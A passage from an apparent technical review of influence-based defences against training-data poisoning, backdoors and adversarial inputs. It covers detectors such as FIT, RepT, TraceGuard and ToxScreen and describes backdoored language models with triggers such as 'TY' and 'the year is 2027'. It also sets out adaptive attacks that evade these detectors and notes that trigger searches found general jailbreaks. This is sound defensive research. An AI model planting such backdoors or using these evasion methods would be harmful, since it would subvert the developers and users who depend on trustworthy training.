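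For example, suppose a test input has nine influence scores: −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 20 and 21. The median is 1 and the tenth-smallest pairwise distance is 2, so Q is 4.44. The two highest scores get anomaly scores of 4.3 and 4.5. They would get only 1.7 and 1.8 using the mean and standard deviation, because the two outliers increase both the mean and the standard deviation.

The third step looks for a group of outliers. If κ is 2, the test input above gets a value of 4.3. An input with scores from −3 to 4 and a single outlier of 21 gets only 0.7, because its second-largest score is ordinary. A natural photograph may have one near-duplicate in the training data, and using the second-largest score keeps that photograph from looking like an attack target. In the text attack described below, varying κ from 1 to 25 changed the AUPRC for finding the target by at most about 2 per cent. Hammoudeh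 and Lowd also found that FIT generally works better when it compares each test input only with others that have the same predicted label.

The first step takes the most computation because the work grows with the product of the numbers of training examples, test inputs and checkpoints. For a text model with 125 million parameters, a rough screen of all the test inputs with very few checkpoints saved time, since only the most suspicious inputs then needed the full calculation.

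### Results on four attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FIT on four published attacks:

- **Speech backdoor.** A short burst of noise at the start of a recording makes the model hear the next digit up, such as "five" instead of "four".
- **Image backdoor.** A changed pixel or faint noise pattern makes the model confuse two classes, such as cars and dogs.
- **Text poisoning.** Fifty altered film reviews, among more than 67,000, change the model's judgement of a chosen phrase.
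- **Image poisoning.** Fifty subtly altered photographs, all with correct labels, make the model misclassify one particular photograph.

FIT found the targets of the first three attacks almost perfectly. It was less accurate on the image poisoning attack, but that attack's single target still had an average rank better than 1.25. The table shows the results of removing the suspected poison using GAS.

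| Attack | Poison in the data | Attack success before | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 1% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 1.5% | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 0.07% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Image poisoning | 0.2% | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

For comparison, an earlier defence designed specifically for the image poisoning attack removed 4.3 per cent of the clean data on average.

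The attack success rate on the analysed target fell to zero in every case, but this is weak evidence because the procedure continues until that prediction changes. The backdoors' effect on other inputs is more informative. After a clean-up based on a single target, the success rate across all targets fell from 100 to 4.7 per cent for the speech backdoor and from 90.5 to 11.9 per cent for the image backdoor. But these removal tests started from a randomly chosen real target, so they assume that the defender has already found one. A defender who picked the wrong input from the ranking would remove clean examples that happen to support the prediction for that input.

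### An attacker who knows the defence

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested attackers trying to evade GAS. In the image backdoor, the attacker could put the trigger on clean photographs that already had little influence on a target. This lowered the AUPRC for finding the poison by only 7 per cent, to 0.93, even when the attacker knew the network's random starting parameters, which a real attacker wouldn't.

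A stronger attacker can optimise the poison. The image poisoning attack adjusts the pixels of the planted photographs until they have the desired effect on several substitute models. Hammoudeh and Lowd added a second goal to this search, keeping the estimated GAS score low. AUPRC for finding the poison fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average rank worsened from 1.16 to 1.28.

That is encouraging, but the test was limited. Estimating GAS took so much memory that the test used 40 planted photographs instead of 50, and fewer substitute checkpoints. An attacker with better hardware might evade the method more successfully. For three of the four pairs of classes, the clean-up also removed only 18 to 36 per cent of the planted photographs before the target's prediction changed and the procedure stopped. This is enough if the attacker cared about only one photograph, but a defender who wants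 to reuse the data would have to keep searching.

Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their method to fail in three situations. An attack that needs very few examples may use fewer than κ, so the third step can miss it. If poisoned examples make up a large share of the data, such as 10 per cent, they are too common to count as outliers. Finally, some attackers may find poison that changes the prediction without appearing more influential than clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd can't rule this out in theory, and whether it is possible probably depends on the model, the data and the target.

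### Measuring influence on smaller training sets

Retraining avoids the problem of small gradients, but leave-one-out retraining still can't detect groups of poisoned examples. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted 50 images with a trigger among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and trained networks on random subsets of the data. Discarding up to half of the data made no difference to the attack, which stopped working only in subsets of between about 10 and 50 per cent. Removing any single image from the full data set therefore had almost no effect, even though the planted images caused the prediction.

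Lin and colleagues estimate each example's average marginal effect over random subsets of many different sizes, since the defender doesn't know in advance at which size the attack will start to fail. They use a regression, as in a datamodel. With 50,000 training examples, an ordinary regression would need at least 50,000 trained models. They assume that only a few examples matter for each prediction, so they use LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The number of models needed then grows in proportion to $k \log N$, where $k$ is the number of examples that matter and $N$ is the total. With 20 planted images, they used about 2,500 models. The defender can reuse the same models to investigate any number of suspicious predictions.

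They also need a way to decide which coefficients are large enough to act on. For each training example, they add a dummy variable to the regression that switches on and off at random with the same probability as the example but has no effect on training. Any apparent effect of a dummy must be due to chance. They flag an example as suspicious only if its coefficient exceeds its dummy's by a margin set to keep the expected share of false alarms below a chosen level.

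Across eight experiments with images and text, between 95 and 100 per cent of the examples the method flagged were poisoned. Recall varied much more. The method found all ten poisoned images in one attack, but only 54 per cent of the 50 planted in CIFAR-10. Recall on the CIFAR-10 attack rose to 87 per cent with more models, which were fine-tuned from the main model on each subset instead of trained from scratch to save time.

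The method can also separate attacks from one another. When Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors of 20 images each in the same data set, the method usually picked out the images behind the prediction under investigation. A detector that looks for clusters of unusual images put nearly all the poisoned images in one group, along with many clean ones.

If the data has natural groups, such as reviews by the same user, a defender can first look for groups that contain poisoned examples and then search within them. On a million product reviews from 300,000 users, this approach found 60 per cent of the poisoned sources, with almost no false alarms, after training 1,500 models. The ungrouped version had found nothing by then. The grouped search could be practical for a company that can retrain a small model many times, but hardly for one that trains large language models.

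### Poisoned fine-tuning data in language models

Renormalisation hasn't solved the problem for language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instructions and answers, 5 per cent of which contained a backdoor. The text "TY" at the start of a prompt triggered the backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the answer. They then prompted the models with the trigger and tested how well various methods ranked the poisoned examples.

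The gradient-based methods did little better than chance. The best of them, LESS, had an AUPRC of 0.113, while a random ranking would score about 0.05. Li and colleagues attribute this to the close resemblance between the clean and poisoned examples. LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so the result shows that dividing by length isn't enough in every setting. It doesn't show that GAS would fail, because the experiment didn't include GAS and LESS also compresses the gradients.

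Their own method, RepT, ranked the poison almost perfectly in all three models. It uses the model's internal representations instead of the gradients of its parameters. For each example, it joins two lists of numbers:

- the representation of the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the answer, which says how that representation would have to change to make the answer more likely

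Two examples get a high score if their combined lists point in similar directions. Both parts of each list come from a single layer, usually where the representation changes most from one layer to the next. Using both parts gave better results than using either alone.

RepT also found harmful answers hidden among harmless ones, with an AUPRC of at least 0.997, compared with 0.59 to 0.73 for LESS. A third test used false facts, such as answers that gave the symbol for silver as "Na". Ordinary influence functions did better on this test than on the other two, with an AUPRC of 0.41 to 0.66, but RepT scored at least 0.93 and could highlight the false symbol within a training example. On a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, RepT took 26 minutes, while LESS took 140 hours.

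The backdoor test favours methods that look for resemblance, as the earlier tests of representation similarity did, because its prompts contained the same trigger as the poisoned examples. Li and colleagues' main experiments didn't include an attacker trying to evade RepT.

### Influence as a first filter

An influence ranking that is too inaccurate to identify poisoned examples by itself can still narrow the search for them. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, use one this way on data for fine-tuning summarisation models. The attacks they study have no trigger. The poisoned summaries reverse the original document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a social bias, and the model learns to do the same to other documents.

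Such an attack affects summaries in general, so the defender doesn't need to find a particular target. Thota and Nilizadeh calculate each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents and keep the 20 per cent with the largest scores, positive or negative. They then check only these examples for signs of the four attacks, for instance by comparing the summary's sentiment with the document's. The same filter might well miss a backdoor, because a backdoor has little effect on clean documents.

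In tests on nine models with 10 per cent poison, the top fifth of the ranking contained 71 to 86 per cent of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and attack. Between 36 and 43 per cent of the candidates were therefore poisoned, so the second check was essential. (Thota and Nilizadeh report even higher recall after the second check, but a step that only removes candidates can't find more poison, so the shares in the top fifth are a better guide.)

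They repair the model by gradient ascent, which means training it in reverse on the suspected examples to raise its loss on them. With parameters $\theta$ and a small step size $\alpha$, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{i \in \text{suspects}} \nabla L(z_i, \theta).$$

They use a step size for gradient ascent well below that of the original fine-tuning, and stop if the quality of summaries on clean documents falls by more than 5 per cent. On average, gradient ascent removed the planted behaviour in 85 per cent of cases and barely affected the quality of other summaries. Deleting the suspect examples and retraining removed it in every case. Gradient ascent took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, so retraining looks like the better choice for these small models. Gradient ascent has a greater advantage for the larger models, where it took about 8 minutes and retraining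 took several hours.

An attacker can weaken the filter by planting a mix of examples with high, medium and low influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh tried this, reported recall fell from 90 to 74 per cent. The real drop may be larger, since only a third of the poisoned examples in that test had high influence.

### Filtering before training

FIT needs a model that has already learned from the poison. So does poison forensics (Shan et al., 2022), which traces attacks through their effects on the model's parameters. Removing the poison before training would be better, but the defender would then have no trained model or gradients to work with.

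*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for models trained on image-text pairs. It starts from the same argument as Hammoudeh and Lowd, that a small set of poisoned examples must have a strong joint influence on training. An influence calculation suggests that this influence depends on how often the attack pattern occurs and whether the examples that carry it push the model in the same direction. Both should leave traces in the data. For instance, if an attacker attaches the same phrase to fifty different images, the captions of those images will be similar to one another but different from the captions of similar images.

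TraceGuard measures six such traces using publicly available image and text models. Two measure whether examples with similar images also have similar text, and vice versa. Others measure how common a phrase is in the data, and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better with the captions of similar images. TraceGuard ranks the examples by several combinations of these measurements and flags those near the top of more than one ranking as suspicious. It then identifies what the suspicious examples have in common, such as a rare phrase, adds any other examples that share it, and determines how much data to remove. It doesn't calculate the influence of any training example on the model the defender will train.

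Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poison and 5.4 per cent of the clean data. The next-best filter removed 46.9 per cent of the poison and 23 per cent of the clean data. In models trained on the filtered data, the attack success rate or equivalent measure was 1 per cent or less for 13 of the attacks. Having less data doesn't explain this. For one attack, removing the same number of examples at random left the success rate above 87 per cent, while TraceGuard reduced it to about 4 per cent.

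A high detection rate doesn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard found 91 per cent of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1 to 94.0 per cent. In a separate test on the same attack, removing only the poison that TraceGuard detected left a success rate of 79 per cent, while removing all of it brought the rate down to 1.6 per cent. The tenth that TraceGuard missed was enough to teach the model the attacker's pattern. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that find only half or two-thirds of the poison, even if they raise few false alarms.

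Li and colleagues report several other weaknesses:

- An attacker who knew the method and alternated between two phrasings cut the share of poison found in one attack from 100 to 13 per cent. The success rate after filtering rose from 1.6 to 16.5 per cent. More thorough disguises sometimes hid almost all the poison, but also made the attack much weaker.
- When they varied the amount of poison in another attack, TraceGuard missed it at all four rates they tried below 5 per cent.
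- It removed 5 to 10 per cent of the data from collections with no poison at all, and 20 per cent from a mixture of several clean sources.

Some poisoned data may contain nothing that a data filter can detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used ordinary-looking answers to make language models favour targets such as the United Kingdom. The effect survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, none of which was an influence estimator.

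### When the training data is unavailable

People who download a model usually don't get its training data, and an attacker may have deleted the poison after use. Without the data, a defender can't calculate influence scores or identify poisoned examples. The defender may still be able to tell that someone has tampered with the model, or even recover the trigger.

To test this, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender in these tests has the model's parameters and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. The defender has no training data or clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

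A simple search worked best. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. This search recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had added the real trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each string in the position used during training, so the test shows only that a defender could recognise the trigger if they happened to try it. The search takes 3.6 million prompts. Searching for longer triggers, such as the phrase "the year is 2027" that they used in one backdoor, would take far more, since trying every pair of the same strings would already take about 86 billion. Other backdoors in the collection respond to a style of writing or to the mention of a famous person, so no fixed string would reveal them.

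Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger, but none recovered one. The methods instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. The researchers also note that some of the poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak, or scored very differently on tests of truthfulness. Either change could be a sign of tampering, even if the defender never finds the trigger.

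For summarisation models, Thota and Nilizadeh propose a test that doesn't require a trigger. They make small changes to the first few sentences of a document, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and measure how much more often the model then leaves those sentences out of its summary. The relative increase averaged 3.0 for clean models and at least 8.2 for poisoned ones, and a threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups completely. Poisoned models apparently rely more on the opening of a document. A defender needs models known to be clean to set the threshold. The defender can use the test to reject a poisoned model, but would still need the training data to repair it by removing the poison.

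## Using influence to detect adversarial inputs and to train more robust models

An adversarial input leaves no training examples to delete, but the model's answer to it still depends on what the model learned from its training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) used this idea to build a detector called NNIF (nearest neighbour influence functions).

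For each input, NNIF compares the training examples that most helped the prediction, according to influence functions, with the input's nearest neighbours in the network's embedding. The embedding is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The most helpful examples tend to be close neighbours of a normal photograph, but they are much further away from an adversarial version of it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an attack has to move the input to a part of the embedding where harmful training examples mislead the network. They support this with experiments but have no proof that every attack must produce this difference in distance.

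### How NNIF works

To check an input, NNIF takes four steps:

1. Calculate the influence of every training example on the network's prediction for the input.
2. Keep the M most helpful examples and the M most harmful ones.
3. Sort the training data by distance from the input in the embedding, and look up the rank and distance of each of the 2M examples.
4. Pass these 4M numbers to a logistic regression, which estimates whether the input is adversarial.

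If M is 2, for instance, the helpful examples for a normal photograph might be its 1st and 4th nearest neighbours, while those for an adversarial one might rank 900th and 6,000th. The defender attacks a set of held-out images, then trains the logistic regression on both the original and the altered versions. The defender can also repeat the third step in every layer of the network to give the regression more features.

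Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF on ResNet-34 networks with three sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes instead of 10) and SVHN (house numbers). They used six attacks and compared NNIF with three other detectors. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) checks whether an input's neighbours in the network have the label that the network predicts. The second detector measures how crowded the embedding is around the input, and the third measures how far the input lies from the centre of the nearest class. The table gives AUC as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

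| Attack | How it alters the image | CIFAR-10: NNIF | CIFAR-10: best rival | CIFAR-100: NNIF | CIFAR-100: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step that raises the loss | 99.96 | 99.80 | 99.96 | 99.87 |
| JSMA | Large changes to a few pixels | 99.50 | 99.56 | 97.50 | 96.44 |
| DeepFool | A short move across the nearest class boundary | 99.32 | 97.49 | 77.17 | 76.71 |
| CW | A search for the smallest change that causes an error | 99.50 | 97.82 | 96.51 | 93.77 |
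| PGD | Many small steps that raise the loss, within a fixed limit | 98.31 | 94.74 | 96.60 | 78.53 |
| EAD | Like CW, but favouring changes to fewer pixels | 95.09 | 89.41 | 74.86 | 78.42 |

NNIF's AUC was at least 96 for every attack on SVHN. Its weakest results were on CIFAR-100, where the network classified only 68 per cent of normal test images correctly.

These figures assume that the defender knows which attack to expect, because Cohen and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression and chose M separately for each attack. When they trained the regression only on FGSM, AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.31 to 81.66 for PGD and from 99.32 to 79.84 for DeepFool. A version that used only the last layer detected these unfamiliar attacks far better, with AUCs of 93.94 for PGD and 97.98 for DeepFool. The extra layers apparently let the regression fit details of the attack it was trained on.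 Even when the regression was trained and tested on the same attack, the extra layers didn't always help. For DeepFool on CIFAR-100, using the last layer alone raised AUC from 77.17 to 84.20.

The distance to the helpful examples provided most of the useful information among the four kinds of feature. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, it gave an AUC of 99.79 alone, and all four gave 99.82. The ranks of the harmful examples were nearly useless, because harmful examples usually belong to other classes and so are distant from both normal and adversarial inputs. Adding the distances to harmful examples helped a little against CW, raising AUC from 97.27 to 98.81. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that a defender could replace the logistic regression with a threshold on the distance to helpful examples. That would leave fewer parameters for an attacker to steal, but NNIF would still need influence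 scores to find the helpful examples.

### The cost of checking each input

NNIF needs an influence score for every training example each time it checks an input, which meant 49,000 scores in these experiments. Cohen and colleagues saved time by scoring a random 10,000 training examples for each test image. They didn't use this shortcut for the held-out images, so preparing the detector for a single attack could take up to 98 million scores (49,000 training examples for each of two versions of 1,000 images). They say NNIF would have to become much faster before anyone could deploy it, and propose a lookup table linking an image's neighbours to the training examples likely to influence it. Storing compressed training gradients, as LoRIF does, would probably also reduce the computation.

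False alarms are another drawback of NNIF. In the test described next, it classified about 92 per cent of inputs correctly before the attacker adapted. If it misclassified 8 per cent of both normal and adversarial inputs, and one input in 1,000 were adversarial, it would raise about 87 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### An attacker who knows about NNIF

Cohen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows how NNIF works and has the training data but not the parameters of the logistic regression. The attacker modifies CW to look for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

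$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2 + c\Big(\ell_{\text{CW}}(x') + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert h(x')-h(z_i)\rVert_1\Big),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $h$ gives the embedding, $\ell_{\text{CW}}$ is low when the network makes the desired error, and $z_1,\dots,z_M$ are the training examples most helpful to the original image. The constant $c$ sets how much the second part matters compared with keeping the change small. On 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the modified attack lowered NNIF's accuracy only from 91.95 to 90.81 per cent, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that NNIF is robust to an attacker who knows about it.

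The evidence for that conclusion is weak. They adapted only one of the six attacks and tested it only against the last layer. More importantly, the attack minimises the wrong distance. NNIF measures how far an altered image is from the examples that help the network's new, incorrect prediction, but the attack pulls the image towards examples that helped the original, correct one, which makes an error harder to cause. The share of images it could make the network misclassify fell from 94 to 86 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 96 to 46 per cent on SVHN.

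Results on the other two data sets were also less reassuring. On SVHN, NNIF's accuracy fell from 94.65 to 75.21 per cent. Cohen and colleagues speculate that this is because the modified attack succeeded only on images that were hard to begin with. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 85.42 to 91.15 per cent, but it fell from 74.09 to 65.48 per cent when NNIF used only the distances to helpful examples.

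A better adaptive attack would first make the network misclassify the image, then find the training examples that help the wrong prediction and move the image closer to them in the embedding. The attacker could update this set of examples every few steps. The attack would not need to differentiate through the choice of examples, which Cohen and colleagues considered infeasible, and the two goals would no longer conflict. Papernot and McDaniel's work suggests that this attack could succeed. They argue that an adversarial input is less likely to be detected if most of its neighbours belong to the wrong class that the network predicts.

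No published attack seems to have broken NNIF, but few researchers appear to have tried. *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* (Tonni and Dras, 2023) adapts the combination of neighbours and influence to text, but a defender would still want to see NNIF withstand a stronger adaptive attack on images.

### Detection by gradient similarity

A year before NNIF, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, proposed a detector that needs less computation than NNIF. Their method uses the estimator now often called GradDot, which leaves out the inverse Hessian. They split each score into the length of the test gradient and its cosine similarity to each training gradient.

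To justify leaving out the Hessian, Dhaliwal and Shintre compared 1,000 training gradients from a handwritten digit classifier with the same gradients multiplied by the estimated inverse Hessian. Each pair pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, and the ratio of their lengths was always close to 100. They conclude that gradient similarity is equivalent to influence. However, heavy damping would produce the same pattern, so the result may only reflect how they estimated the inverse Hessian. In the GPT-2 comparison described earlier, leaving out curvature made the scores far less accurate.

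A detector doesn't need to measure influence accurately, as long as its measurements separate adversarial inputs from normal ones. On handwritten digits, most attacks made the test gradient longer because they left the image near a class boundary, where a small change in the parameters has a large effect on the loss. The exception was an attack that keeps altering the image after the model's first error, pushing it well past the boundary. It made the gradient longer for only 64 per cent of digits and 2 per cent of photographs. The highest cosine similarity to any training example changed more consistently, falling for at least 93 per cent of digits under every attack and for 64 to 87 per cent of photographs.

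A logistic regression on the cosine similarities had an AUC of 99 to 100 per cent on the digits, on photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes and on Android malware. The attackers in this test didn't know about the detector. Dhaliwal and Shintre then designed attacks on a simpler version, which applied one threshold to gradient length and another to the highest cosine similarity. In a two-stage attack, the attacker first alters an image in the usual way to cause an error. The attacker then finds the training example whose gradient is most similar to the altered image's, and adjusts the image to increase that similarity and shorten its gradient while keeping the error.

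The detector's AUC stayed between 87 and 96 per cent on the digits, and most attacks had to alter the images much more than before. On the photographs, AUC fell to between 50 and 59 per cent, little or no better than chance. Some of these attacks needed only slightly larger changes, with the average size rising from 5.43 to 5.61 for one and from 4.42 to 4.61 for another. Dhaliwal and Shintre didn't run the adaptive attacks on malware, where the detector's near-perfect AUC would have mattered most to a security company.

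This is a harder test than the one Cohen and colleagues used for NNIF, because the second stage starts from the wrong prediction and looks for training examples that agree with it. The way NNIF chooses examples makes the same approach harder without ruling it out.

### Comparing a model with one trained on less data

Removing unusual training examples is another way to detect adversarial inputs. In *Less is More* (Liu, Chen and Chen, 2018), the defender trains one model on all the data and a second on a culled set, then looks for inputs on which the two disagree. To cull the set, the defender discards images whose correct label gets a low probability, either from the original model or from a model trained on clear examples such as computer fonts. The paper starts from Koh and Liang's observation that ambiguous images can be highly influential, but its method doesn't calculate influence.

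Liu and colleagues measure disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the original model gives class $i$ the probability $P(i)$ and the culled model gives it $Q(i)$, the divergence is

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

For handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.0068 let 98 per cent of normal images through. This is a small disagreement, since with two classes, a drop from 99 to 90 per cent in the probability of the first class gives a divergence of 0.071, about ten times the threshold. The detector caught between 96 and 100 per cent of CW attacks on digits. It caught only 34 per cent of images made by five steps of a simpler gradient attack, though the culled model still classified nearly all of those correctly.

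Checking an input takes one pass through each of two networks, which is far less computation than NNIF requires. However, the attacks targeted only the culled model, and Liu and colleagues left to future work the case of an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could look for an image that both models misclassify in the same way, which would leave little disagreement to measure.

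Culling also made the second model somewhat harder to attack. CW still succeeded, but it needed larger changes to the images. Culling also lowered accuracy on normal images. For house numbers, accuracy fell from 94.3 to 92.7 per cent when the cutoff removed 6 per cent of the training data, and to 89.4 per cent when it removed 30 per cent.

### Hard examples in adversarial training

The usual way to make a network resist adversarial inputs is adversarial training, which uses altered images as training data. At each step, an attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that most raises the loss on a training image, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower that loss:

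$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i,\,\theta).$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Researchers judge the result by its accuracy on unaltered test images (standard accuracy) and on test images under attack (robust accuracy).

Some training images seem to lower robust accuracy, but the main studies of them don't use influence estimators. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) ranked images by learning stability, the share of passes through the training data after which the network classifies the image correctly under attack, and averaged the rankings from ten training runs. The lowest-ranked images were mostly ambiguous, such as those showing objects that people would struggle to name if the image were slightly altered, and few were mislabeled.

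In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead count how often the network misclassifies each unaltered image during training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) rank images by their loss early in a single run, mainly to save computation. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results when each group removed a fifth of the training images. The networks, training methods and test attacks differ between studies, so only changes within a study are comparable.

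| Study and training method | Images removed | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, PGD | Least stable | 48.12 → 48.24 | 83.92 → 82.26 |
| Dong and colleagues, TRADES | Least stable | 48.18 → 49.35 | 81.73 → 78.16 |
| Lee and colleagues, PGD | Hardest | 51.80 → 53.36 | 87.19 → 84.70 |
| Lee and colleagues, PGD | Easiest | 51.80 → 49.71 | 87.19 → 87.27 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, one-step attack | Highest and lowest loss | 44.59 → 37.84 | 79.68 → 70.71 |
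| Kaufmann and colleagues, one-step attack | Random | 44.59 → 39.63 | 79.68 → 73.26 |

(TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances standard accuracy against stability under attack.)

Removing hard images raised robust accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 points in the first two studies, but usually lowered standard accuracy by more. In a fourth setting, with larger alterations during PGD training, Dong and colleagues found that both accuracies improved. They warn that removing images is a way to study the problem, not a recommended defence. The benefit also shrank as they made the network larger, and in their largest network, removing images reduced robust accuracy.

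Kaufmann and colleagues' result depends on which end of the loss ranking they cut. On CIFAR-10, low-loss images were essential, and removing only high-loss images was slightly worse than removing images at random. A loss measured early in one run is presumably much noisier than an average over ten complete runs. On handwritten digits, removing 60 per cent of the data, chosen by loss, left robust accuracy at 70.11 per cent, compared with 70.05 for the full set, but results varied by seven or eight points between runs.

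*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, gives a more basic reason for doubt. Selecting examples can leave a gap between the classes in the training data, which helps methods such as nearest-neighbour classification. But it doesn't separate the classes in the distribution the data came from, and the survey concludes that the strategy doesn't work for more complex classifiers. The gains in the table show that this conclusion is too broad, but they are small enough that some caution is still justified.

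### Why hard images cause trouble, and a gentler repair

Lee and colleagues argue that attacking images during training increases the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones. Suppose that in a logistic regression an easy image has a score of 4 for the correct class, a hard image has a score of 0.5, and an attack lowers each score by 1. The probability of the wrong label, which sets the size of the gradient, rises from 0.02 to 0.05 for the easy image and from 0.38 to 0.62 for the hard one, so the attack adds more to the hard image's gradient.

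The network then appears to memorise the hard examples. After adversarial training on all of CIFAR-10, a network could correctly classify up to 100 per cent of the hardest 5,000 training images under attack, while a network trained without those images got almost none right. When Lee and colleagues trained on only the 10,000 hardest images, ordinary training still gave 78 per cent standard accuracy, about the same as with the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training gave 20 per cent standard accuracy and 9 per cent robust accuracy, the latter below the 10 per cent expected by chance. They also prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy in a simplified model, but the proof assumes that hard examples contain no features that survive an attack, so the experiments are more persuasive.

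Since the best number of images to remove varies with the data and the strength of the attack, Lee and colleagues keep every image and soften the labels of hard ones. If an image's difficulty is $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, its recorded label gets the weight

$$1-(1-\lambda)s,$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. With $\lambda=0.6$, the easiest image keeps a weight of 1, an image of middling difficulty gets 0.8 and the hardest gets 0.6. The network is then under less pressure to memorise an answer it can't justify from the image.

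On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.80 to 54.03 per cent and left standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.13 per cent. Softening all labels by the same average amount gave a robust accuracy of only 51.99 per cent, so the difficulty ranking contributed to the gain. The method also improved robust accuracy on the other three data sets tested, though standard accuracy sometimes fell slightly.

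The size of such gains depends heavily on the attack used to measure them. On house numbers, Lee and colleagues' method raised accuracy under PGD from 53 to 77 per cent, but under a stronger attack accuracy rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. Dong and colleagues found that a published method that weights training images differently beat ordinary adversarial training by 7 points under PGD but lost to it by 16 points under a stronger set of attacks. A defender who changes the training data should therefore test the new model with several strong attacks, including some that don't use gradients.

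### What influence can add to adversarial training

Difficulty rankings show which images are hard for a network to learn, but influence can connect training images to a particular failure. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) uses Koh and Liang's method to compare an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10. The most influential training images for the adversarially trained network looked more like the test image to a human than those for the ordinary network did. An analyst could use this comparison to check whether adversarial training has changed what the network relies on, which robust accuracy alone doesn't show.

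Influence can also guide data selection. Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, estimate how each training example affects a chosen goal, such as accuracy, fairness or robustness, and select data accordingly. Their method applies to convex models, where influence functions are most reliable, or to a convex stand-in for a more complex model. They report improvements in several settings, including attacks that alter inputs after training. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2024) drops the Hessian, as Dhaliwal and Shintre did, and applies the resulting scores to robustness too. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) uses similar gradient comparisons to choose which images to attack during training, so the defender doesn't have to attack them all.

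To apply the idea to an adversarially trained network, a defender would use the gradients of the altered images. If $\delta_t$ and $\delta_i$ are the worst changes to the test image and to training image $i$, removing image $i$ should change the loss under attack by about

$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(x_t+\delta_t,y_t,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_i+\delta_i,y_i,\hat\theta).$$

A negative value means that the image lowers robustness on that test input. The estimate is probably less accurate than usual, because the worst-case perturbation of each training image depends on the parameters. The matrix $H$ should account for this dependence, but an ordinary Hessian computed with the perturbations held fixed does not.

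Better data selection can't replace adversarial training. In Dhaliwal and Shintre's experiments, networks with ordinary training correctly classified at most 9 per cent of attacked digits and 5 per cent of attacked photographs. Adversarial training gave the CIFAR-10 networks in the table a robust accuracy of about 45 to 52 per cent before any images were removed, and the best change to the data added about two percentage points.

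The influence formula also assumes that the attacker keeps using the old change $\delta_t$. Against a retrained model, the attacker can search for a new change, and the worst one does at least as much damage as the old one. A defender who removes or relabels images based on these scores therefore has to run a new attack on the retrained model, because its accuracy on the old adversarial images tends to overstate its safety.

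## Finding harmless-looking data that weakens a language model's safety

Training data can weaken a model's defences even if nobody has tampered with the data. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and other people then fine-tune those models on their own data. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. A content filter can't easily find the examples responsible, because they contain nothing harmful. Influence analysis has a better chance because it measures how each example would change the model.

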